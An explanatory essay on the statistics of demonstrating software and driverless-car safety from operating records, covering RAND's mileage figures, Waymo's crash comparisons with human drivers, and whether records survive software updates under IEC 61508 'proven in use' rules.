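# Why statistical reliability demonstrations fail for systems whose behavior keeps shifting

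## What a reliability demonstration is and how many miles it takes

A reliability demonstration uses a system's operating record to support a statistical claim about its future. If the system has run with few or no failures, an engineer infers, with a stated confidence, that its failure rate is below a stated level. International standards for industrial electronics and railway signalling accept such arguments under the name "proven in use". Surgeons use the same arithmetic to put an upper limit on the risk of complications they have not yet seen, and engineers and regulators argue over how far it can show that a driverless car is safe.

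The inference depends on the system staying as it was while the record built up. That is a fair assumption for a batch of relays, but it is harder to defend for a car that keeps getting new software, a taxi service that moves into new cities, or an AI system that keeps producing behavior that did not appear in testing. People disagree about what a good record still proves in those cases, and the disagreement is easier to follow once the basic calculation is clear.

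Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has covered n miles without a fatal crash. Its failure rate is the expected number of failures of a given kind per mile (for other systems, per hour or per use). The benchmark rate is the rate the fleet has to beat, usually that of human drivers. The operational profile is the situations the cars meet, such as dry motorways, turns across traffic and children near parked vans, and how often they meet each one. Stationarity is the assumption that neither the cars nor the operational profile changes between the recorded miles and the period someone wants to predict.

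Software can have a failure rate even though a program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time, because the inputs can arrive at random. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the main international standard for safety-related electronics, gives this argument, which is the usual reply to engineers who deny that software can have a failure rate. The rate therefore describes the car and its roads together, and a change in either can change it.

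### From a clean record to a bound

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, did the calculation that later work on driverless cars keeps returning to. Let F be the probability of a failure in any one mile, and R = 1 − F the probability of getting through that mile without one. If the miles are independent of each other, the probability of n clean miles in a row is R^n. When R^n is small, luck becomes a poor explanation for a clean record, and the confidence C is the remainder:

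C = 1 − R^n

Solving for the distance gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so R, the probability of driving a mile without a death, was 0.9999999891. Demonstrating that reliability with 95% confidence requires n = 275 million miles without a death.

For very small F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. So the highest failure rate compatible with a failure-free record at 95% confidence, called the zero-failure bound, is about 3 divided by n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report series of operations with no deaths, credits it to Hanley, and limits it to more than 30 patients. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multiplier for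 industrial software, and 4.6 for 99% confidence. To support a rate below one failure in 100 million hours with 95% confidence, a single machine would have to run without failure for about 34,000 years.

By 2015 Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a death. The bound for that record is three divided by 1.3 million, or roughly 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Nothing in the record suggested that the cars were that dangerous, but it was too short to rule that out.

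In the classical calculation, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. It is easily misread as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its target, which is how Ladkin and Littlewood themselves explain it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two meanings in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. To get a probability that this particular car is safe, an assessor must also state what they believed before the test.

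Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test. It would average about 1.5 deaths per 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of covering that distance without one. Kalra and Paddock therefore present 275 million miles as a minimum.

### Mileage when failures occur

Once failures are allowed, the mileage required depends on what the tester wants to know. Kalra and Paddock also examined how precisely a driving record can estimate the failure rate and how much driving it takes to show an improvement on humans. They considered each question against the human rates for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes. The figures below all use 95% confidence.

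| What the miles are meant to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate estimated to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the benchmark, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

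To estimate a failure rate, a tester needs failures to count. With x failures on record, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. If the failures are deaths, a 20% margin requires x = (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths, which take 8.8 billion miles to accumulate at the human rate. The required number of deaths is the same however safe the cars are, so a fleet ten times safer than human drivers would need 88 billion miles to estimate its own death rate with the same precision.

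Showing that the fleet beats human drivers takes a different formula. Write H for the human rate and λ for the fleet's true rate:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 sets a 5% chance of declaring an improvement when there is none. The 0.842 gives the study 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a fleet 20% safer than humans, the result is 11.3 billion miles. Without the power requirement, the figure falls to about 5 billion, but the study then has only a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

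The miles needed here depend most on how much safer the car is than a human driver, and a larger difference takes fewer miles to show. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, and the distance grows without limit as the difference approaches zero. The formula is unreliable for very large improvements because it uses an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend for records with more than 30 failures. For a fleet 90% safer than humans, it gives about 70 million miles, well below the 275 million required even with no deaths. An exact calculation for that fleet gives roughly 435 million miles, with one death permitted.

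Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles, 400 years for the 8.8 billion and 518 for the 11.3 billion. Derek Jones, a software engineer writing on a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, called the 400-year figure silly: 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the RAND figures concern a car that still needs permission for mass use. Whether a car already in mass use has proved safe enough is a separate question. Most airliner types turn out to have few accidents, but regulators have to judge at certification whether a new type will be one of them. Jones is right that a larger fleet takes less time, and Waymo, the robotaxi company, now drives more than 4 million miles a week,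 over nine times the pace of RAND's imaginary fleet. Strigini's point also holds, because a larger fleet doesn't reduce the number of miles needed or settle what to do before they have been driven.

A demonstration takes fewer miles if it counts events more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, argued that crashes are the more practical measure, because seat belts and airbags will continue to prevent deaths in crashes no matter who is driving. He read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be needed, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. Counting crashes instead of deaths requires the extra assumption that driverless cars have the same mix of mild and severe crashes as human drivers.

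### The benchmark rate moves as well

So far H has been a fixed number, but Kalra and Paddock warn that it changes. They call human performance "a moving target", noting that the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, puts the rate at 1.08 in 2014, 1.38 in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025. A fleet that had driven 220 million miles without a death would have passed against the 2021 rate but not the 2025 rate, with no change to the cars.

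The death rate varies more by place than by year. In the same estimates for 2025, Rhode Island has 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles and New Mexico has 1.59. A system would therefore need about 640 million miles without a death to show that it matches local drivers in Rhode Island, but about 190 million in New Mexico. The national rate also depends on the source. For January to June 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 1.02, while the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12.

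The required mileage also depends on the comparison group. RAND's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes motorcyclists, who die at a rate of about 23 per 100 million miles. Excluding them lowers the benchmark and raises the required mileage. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* adds that the new cars in a robotaxi fleet are much safer than the average American vehicle, which is about 12 years old, so part of any advantage over the national rate may come from the vehicle rather than the driver. Kalra and Paddock also cite an estimate that official counts miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes, which would put the true human rates nearer 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. They treated the human rate, H, as known exactly, and say that allowing for its uncertainty would raise the required mileage further.

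### What the formulas take for granted

Multiplying R by itself n times is legitimate only if the miles are independent trials. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, treat each decision by a car's safety monitor as one trial and concede that independence is "only approximate, at best", because successive decisions are related. The car industry's standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, ISO 21448, needs the same assumption. Its worked example derives a test distance for automatic emergency braking from a Poisson model, the continuous counterpart of RAND's formula. According to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, that model requires independent events, an expected count that grows in proportion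 to distance, and practically no chance of two events at once. Deaths don't fit the last requirement well because one crash can kill several people, so fatal crashes would be a better unit to count.

The formulas also use a single R for every mile, which is valid only if the failure rate is constant. Zhao and colleagues note that this implies a "finalised" version of the car in unchanging conditions. They still defend the assumption as a first approximation in some cases. If a simple safety subsystem, separate from the learned driving software, prevents most accidents, the overall rate might stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. If the rate does change, the calculation gives an average over versions of the car that may no longer exist.

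The demonstration also depends on the operational profile. Bishop suggested running 100 cars for a year. Thomas (2016), replying in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added only that the cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers they are compared with. Frequency matters because a test fleet that has met every kind of road, but has met the easy ones too often, will look more reliable than it is.

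Ladkin and Littlewood are stricter, and require the inputs in future use to have a distribution identical to the one in the record. Their example is software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches on its maintenance mode. The operating history doesn't contain that combination, because nobody thought maintenance was relevant to normal use. A new customer whose equipment occasionally produces it will see the software fail repeatedly, even though the old and new inputs match in every other respect. Taken literally, the requirement for identical distributions would disqualify almost every real record. But the example shows that requiring only similar distributions isn't safe, because a tiny difference in inputs can account for nearly all of the risk.

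Strigini accepts that these assumptions are normally false but still thinks the calculation is worth doing, because it describes the best case, in which every recorded mile is relevant. If the evidence falls short even then, the claim is too optimistic and can be rejected without arguing about changing conditions. RAND's figures are therefore more useful for rejecting a safety claim than for supporting one, since a fleet that drives 275 million miles without a fatality has met the target only if the assumptions hold.

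When a system has driven too few miles, the formulas can be used to calculate how many more it needs. More miles of the same kind don't help if the miles no longer describe the system. The calculation doesn't reveal this problem either, because a short record gives a wide bound but a long one gives a narrow bound even when it is out of date. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model* described developers who take their operating hours to a safety assessor, point to the table of required failure-free hours in IEC 61508, and ask for approval. They had enough hours, but in some cases the software had gone through many versions while the hours were adding up.

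## The view that a large fleet record can show safety

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is about 200 times the distance Google's test cars had covered by 2015, and just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock of RAND gave as the minimum needed to demonstrate safety in terms of deaths. People who think a fleet this large can demonstrate its safety accept RAND's arithmetic. They point out that its most discouraging figures were for deaths and for a car only 20% safer than a human driver, whereas Waymo reports much larger reductions in injuries, which are common enough to measure.

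In a September 24, 2026 post, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. Its safety data page gives the same figures for five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly.

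| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires from companies running automated cars. These reports include very minor contact, and in 41% of the collisions Waymo analyzed for severity, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely report such collisions to the police, so comparing all crashes would make the robotaxis look worse than they are. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. For the most severe category, it requests the police report and counts the crash if an officer recorded an incapacitating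 injury or a death. Waymo includes crashes regardless of who was at fault and whether the injured person was a Waymo rider, a cyclist or a passenger in another car.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on the types of road the robotaxis use and excludes freeways. Crash rates vary within a county, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the traffic counts are annual averages.

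The rates count crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile, a choice that can change the result by a factor of almost two. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi that covers 100 miles before hitting a human-driven car also has one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing its one crash per 100 miles with the humans' one crash per 200 would wrongly make it look twice as dangerous.

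NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo multiplies the reported human injury crash rate by about 1.47. Without this adjustment, the fleet would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so if police records miss some of those too, the true reductions are larger than the table shows.

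Nearly all the statistical uncertainty in the percentages comes from Waymo's crash counts, because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities. Waymo calculated that once the human sample exceeds 100 million miles, making it larger hardly narrows the interval. Kalra and Paddock's simplification of treating the human rate as exact therefore changes the interval little, though the interval doesn't account for bias in the benchmark.

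### Published studies and outside checks

Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and sorted the crashes into 11 types. The fleet had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments than the human benchmark. The largest reduction, 96% (interval 87% to 99%), was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also fell significantly, and no crash type was significantly worse than the benchmark.

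Waymo supplies the mileage, but outsiders can check the crashes against federal reports, and Waymo publishes the list it used. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US group funded by insurers, did its own count and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to police (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need Waymo's mileage. That method can't produce a crash rate, but its results agree with the large reductions at intersections.

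Insurance claims help answer Koopman's objection that robotaxis are newer than the average car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Compared with all drivers, the fleet had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Vehicle age therefore explains very little of the difference.

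Another check is to read the crash reports. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 72 of them, another road user ran into the Waymo, 48 times from behind. Waymo wrote the reports, so their descriptions call for some caution, but a rear-end collision with a car waiting at a red light is hard to describe misleadingly.

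### Injuries are far past the thresholds

In 2020, Waymo had a record of 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) concluded that this mileage was enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in the two lowest severity classes.

The differences have since turned out to be very large, so fewer miles are needed. With the rates in the table, a fleet would need fewer than 2 million miles to show, at 95% confidence and 80% power, that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. For serious injuries, it would need about 14 million. Waymo has driven more than 100 times the first distance and 19 times the second. It has also passed the 161 million miles that RAND calculated for showing a 20% improvement in injuries, though the two sets of figures don't match exactly because RAND used a national rate of injured people.

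The fleet's injury rate is also known fairly precisely. With 183 crashes, the margin of error is 1.96/√183, or about 15% of the estimate. The rate of serious crashes is much less certain because there were only three, and the expected number could plausibly be anything from 0.6 to 8.8. But human drivers would have had 58, so even 8.8 would be a large improvement, and a tester can know that the rate is well below the benchmark without knowing it precisely.

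### Deaths are not

At least two fatal crashes occurred in the period and places that Waymo's figures cover. NBC Bay Area described a January 2025 wreck in San Francisco as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcycle hit the back of a Waymo that was entering a parking lot. The rider landed in front of another car and died in hospital, Understanding AI reports.

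Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 2.7. The national rate for human drivers is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet's true rate could be a twelfth of the human rate or more than double it. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, which is too close to two to show a difference. The benchmark is also rough because it counts people killed instead of crashed vehicles and includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately.

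At least one more person has died since. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The robotaxi was empty and had slowed down, according to Alvarez's *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (2026). Dallas isn't one of the five areas in the analysis. In November a crash involving two Waymos in Phoenix left one person with life-threatening injuries, according to Wong's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (2026).

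The human benchmark includes blameless drivers, so the fleet's record has to include crashes that somebody else caused. Leaving those crashes out would give a record with fewer deaths, or none. Even with no fatal crashes, the zero-failure bound would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly level with the national human rate.

The 95% reduction in serious injuries also doesn't establish a similar reduction in deaths. It would do so only if the mix of severities were the same as for human drivers. If both fatal crashes are among the three in Waymo's most severe category, two-thirds of those crashes were fatal, a far higher share than among human drivers. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but a pattern is plausible because a careful robotaxi can avoid causing crashes while still being exposed to other people's reckless driving.

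Waymo's researchers produced a different kind of evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulating them with the Waymo software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers have, but reconstructions of those crashes can't include a new kind that only a driverless car would cause.

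More driving could still settle the question. If the fleet has no fatal crashes beyond the two so far, it would need about 580 million miles in total to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is below RAND's benchmark of 1.09. At 4 million miles a week, it would reach that total around the end of 2027. Few people in 2016 would have expected a test of that size to finish so soon.

### One record from many versions

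Waymo changed its software many times while these miles were adding up, and RAND's formulas allow for only one failure rate. For a claim about the past, this matters less than it seems to. Suppose version 1 drove m₁ miles at a failure rate of λ₁, version 2 drove m₂ miles at λ₂, and so on. The pooled record estimates

average rate = (m₁λ₁ + m₂λ₂ + ...) / (m₁ + m₂ + ...)

If the crashes are independent, their total follows a Poisson distribution even when the versions have different crash rates. The intervals in the table are therefore valid for this average. Stationarity isn't needed to conclude that the fleet had fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had.

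A prediction needs something that carries over to the next version, and the best candidate is the developer. On this argument, the record tests the whole organization that produces the software, including its engineers, simulations, release checks and the remote staff who advise cars in unusual situations. If the advantage has lasted through many versions, the organization has shown that it can change the system safely. Waymo comes close to this argument when it treats results on the road as a check on its internal approval process and says they build confidence that the process will work in new areas.

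Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers has lasted. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 7.1 million miles, through October 2023. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* gives that study's result as an 80% reduction in injury crashes. Waymo reported an 82% reduction at both 170 million and 220 million miles. For serious injuries, the reduction grew from 85% at 56.7 million miles, which Boing Boing (2025) reported, to 95% now.

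These figures are cumulative, however, so a recent decline in safety would be slow to appear in them. A better test is to subtract the totals Waymo published through December 2025 from those through June 2026. That leaves about 100 million miles, in which the fleet had roughly 64 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 361. The reduction is again 82%, and for airbag deployments it is about 79%. The cumulative count of serious crashes stayed at three, although the human rate would have added about 20. This last result may look slightly better than it should, because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, and recent reports are the most likely to be missing. The subtraction is also approximate, since the June totals include Atlanta and the December ones didn't. Even so, these numbers are hard to reconcile with a fleet that was becoming less safe as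 its software changed.

### What must be true of the releases

The argument supports a prediction only if the next release comes from the same process as the earlier ones and has a similar chance of being unacceptable. The sample size is then the number of releases, however many miles were driven on each. By the same zero-failure bound, if 30 independent releases have all been acceptable, the chance that the next one is unacceptable could still be as high as 10% at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 acceptable releases. Successive releases share most of their code, so they are not fully independent, and the effective sample size is probably smaller than the number of releases.

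A fleet record can also show safety only if no release is far worse than the rest. If one release in 100 has a failure rate 100 times the normal one, and every release drives the same distance, the long-run average rate doubles. Yet a developer has a 61% chance of getting through 50 releases without a bad one, and its record would then show only half the true long-run risk. Withdrawing a bad release quickly would reduce the damage, but the fleet's safety would then depend on how fast someone notices the problem.

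A pooled average can also hide a bad release that has already happened. Suppose Waymo's cars had crashed as often as human drivers for one week, over 4 million miles. They would have had about 12 extra injury crashes, and the overall reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%. At the human rate, a week of driving produces less than one serious crash on average, so there's a 42% chance that the bad week would have added no serious crashes. Waymo has recalled its software more than once, so released versions do sometimes have faults.

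Waymo defends pooling by noting that safety researchers often combine several manufacturers' automatic emergency brakes in one study, and that dividing the miles would weaken the statistics. Both points are correct, but such a study measures how much the technology has helped on average and provides little information about one manufacturer's newest brakes.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes with contact to its own vehicle, so it misses some failures. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo, so the comparison excludes the crash. The rule is a fair way to count, because police data on human drivers have the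 same limitation, but it leaves out a type of harm that a driverless car may cause more often than a person would.

Failures that hit many cars at once are even harder to see in an average. Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. In early April its cars suddenly stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that this seems to have caused several crashes. When one fault can stop a whole fleet, the miles driven by different cars are not independent trials, so the true uncertainty is wider than the Poisson interval.

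Waymo tests each candidate software release against separate acceptance criteria rather than approving it based on the pooled record. It says that whether a new release is safe is a different question from how the fleet has compared with human drivers so far.

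## The view that a record covers only the version and conditions that produced it

Waymo tests each release separately, which fits a stricter view of operating records that comes from people who assess software for reactors, aircraft and industrial plants. On this view, failure-free hours are evidence only about the version that ran for those hours, under the conditions it met. If the developer changes the software, or a customer uses it differently, the count starts again. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, state most bluntly that a reliability claim holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware, and that a new version means repeating the experiment.

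### How far a clean record reaches

Even when nothing changes, a failure-free record supports only a modest prediction. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what an observer with no other information should expect from a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing.

They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, so the probability of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). To represent ignorance, they give every possible value of λ the same weight. A clean run of t₀ hours has probability e^(−λt₀), which makes high rates less credible, and Bayes' theorem turns the flat starting belief into the distribution t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over that distribution gives

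R = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upward. When t equals t₀, R is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For a 99% chance of getting through the next 1,000 hours, the observer would need to have seen 99,000 clean ones.

This result agrees with the zero-failure bound. Under the same flat starting belief, the probability that λ is above 3/t₀ is e^(−3), or about 5%. Someone who accepts that starting belief can therefore read the bound as a 95% probability that λ is at most 3/t₀.

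Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat belief is unrealistic, so they also considered an observer who has some faith in the developers. In their example, this observer can conclude after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure that the software has an even chance of running for a million hours, but only if they put that chance at 46% before the test began. The test therefore raised their estimate by only four percentage points.

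In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to test software to the standard aircraft need. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, or an average of one failure in 10 billion hours. Running several copies at once shortens the testing time.

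| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These are minimum times, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. Butler and Finelli also thought more than 10 copies would rarely be affordable.

The benchmark for cars is much easier to reach. At the 25 miles per hour that Kalra and Paddock assumed, American drivers have about one death per 3.7 million hours, roughly 2,700 times the failure rate allowed for Butler and Finelli's aircraft system. Butler and Finelli would class that as only "moderate" reliability. A large robotaxi fleet could therefore complete a test that would be infeasible for an airliner, though slowly, and only if the software stays the same throughout.

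### Why a change restarts the count

Butler and Finelli assumed that each input has the same probability of causing a failure, p. They note in a footnote that if this probability varies, the tester must estimate a function, p(t), with separate trials for each point in time that matters, which requires even more testing. They had in mind a probability that varies during a flight. Software updates create a similar problem, made harder because a version usually stops collecting miles on the day its successor replaces it.

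Littlewood and Strigini explain why miles from earlier versions can't simply be added to the current version's record. Reliability growth models, which predict future reliability from the trend of failures during debugging, mostly assume that repairs work, or that the occasional bad one averages out. For safety-critical software, Littlewood and Strigini reject that assumption because "the potential increase in unreliability due to a bad fix is unbounded". A repair may not only fail to remove the original fault but also introduce a new one, which can make the program less reliable by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair.

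The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the harm from an update is "unbounded". The expected harm from the next update is the chance that it is bad multiplied by how much worse a bad update would make the system. A developer can estimate that chance from past updates, but if nothing limits how much worse the system could get, even a long series of harmless updates doesn't limit the expected harm.

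Littlewood and Strigini, however, say that once the repaired program has run cleanly for long enough, the new and earlier evidence together support confidence in the whole program. Daniels and Tudor also let a developer keep the old data after a change, if the developer can justify why the change doesn't invalidate them. In practice, the strict view puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to reuse the old data.

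### The conditions for "proven in use"

IEC 61508 ranks safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. The table of failure-free hours that developers bring to their assessors is in Annex D of its seventh part. Besides identical distributions of past and future inputs, Ladkin and Littlewood require the following before the hours count:

- The program is deterministic and "effectively stateless", so the same input always gives the same output, and nothing left over from one run affects the next.
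- The likelihood of failure stays constant over time.
- Someone has detected and recorded every failure, including any that another failure hid.
- There is very high assurance that no unnoticed feature of the surroundings affected the record.

More programs count as stateless than the term suggests. A program that watches for a rapid rise in temperature has to remember earlier readings, but engineers can treat the whole sequence of readings as one input. Many reactor protection systems also count as stateless because they reset completely after each use.

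The requirement that the surroundings stay the same is easy to break without knowing it. In one assessment, a developer insisted that its software didn't use GPS and had tried to make sure of it. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working. Hours of good operation with a GPS signal would have shown little about how the software would behave without one, and the developer wouldn't have known to mention the difference.

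Ladkin and Littlewood's main example of a long record that doesn't count is an operating system with about 100 million logged hours without a relevant failure. A client wants to use it for a SIL 3 function, which must have less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. By their arithmetic, 30 million hours without a failure would be enough at 95% confidence. The table in Annex D, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, gives 300 million because it uses the stricter end of the SIL 3 range. More hours alone would not solve the client's problem, though.

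Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, explains that an operating system's condition depends on its history. One that is microseconds away from a crash is in a different condition from one that has just started, so the assumption of a constant failure rate doesn't hold. A more plausible trial is a whole session, from start-up to shutdown, with everything that happens in between as the input. Each session in the log has probably occurred only once. Ladkin concludes that future use would have to consist of exactly the same sessions for the log to apply to it, and sees no practical way to show that it will.

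That conclusion is too strict. A log can support predictions about future sessions as long as they come from the same distribution as the logged ones, just as a pollster can predict an election without questioning the same voters again. But the client still has to show that the distribution is the same, and a log of other people's sessions can't establish how a new customer will use the system.

The IEC, which publishes the standard, has become more cautious about such claims. Its supplement *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) covers "proven in use" claims for software only at SIL 1 and SIL 2. It also warns that hidden internal states can change how software runs even when the recorded conditions are the same. The next edition revises Annex D, and voting on that edition closed on November 13, 2026, according to the IEC. The 61508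 Association's *Standards Development* lists early 2027 as the likely publication date. A committee member wrote in the mailing-list thread *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* that nearly everyone thinks the old annex is inadequate, but people disagree about what to add.

Daniels and Tudor would go further and largely replace these statistics with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification. They imagine a program that can't handle February 29. If it had started on March 1, 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing, then failed the next day. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that the record justified no confidence about that day, because statistics apply only to the operational profile the tester observed. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to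 a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, called the example a textbook sampling mistake. Both replies are right about the statistics, but they don't remove the practical problem. An assessor who knew that leap days mattered would have tested one, but the dangerous cases are those that nobody thought to include.

Littlewood and Strigini also describe a case where the method worked. The main software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and engineers eventually demonstrated this with high confidence through statistical testing. Demonstrating it at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. A reactor needs an emergency shutdown less than once a year, so testers have to create the demands artificially.

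For a system like this, the strict view is practical because engineers can repeat the whole test for each new version. Testing time depends heavily on how often the system has to act. By Butler and Finelli's formulas, if each test takes a tenth of a second, their aircraft target takes 1.14 million years to test for a system that receives 10 inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives an input once a month. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) added that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is faithful and whether it checks the system's answers correctly. A car continuously receives new and highly varied input, so it is much closer to the aircraft than to the reactor.

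### A fleet that updates every quarter

Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter, close to Waymo's present pace, and installs a new version at the start of each quarter. In five years it drives a billion miles with 20 versions and never has a fatal crash. Under the strict view, each version's record covers only the 50 million miles it drove.

If the company pools the miles, the zero-failure bound is 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the human rate of 1.09. On the strict view, each version has only its own 50 million miles, so its bound is 3 divided by 50 million, or 6 deaths per 100 million miles. That is 5.5 times the human rate, and driving for another five years wouldn't improve it. To bring its bound down to the human rate, a version would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take more than 16 months.

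This matters in practice because a version five times as deadly as human drivers would still have about a 7% chance of finishing its quarter without a death.

The quarterly updates hardly affect a test of the injury rate. RAND's benchmark requires 3.9 million miles without an injury, which this fleet can drive in about a week. If one injury occurs, the requirement rises to about 6.2 million miles, or 11 days of driving. The company could therefore check each version's injury rate and still have most of the quarter left to use the result.

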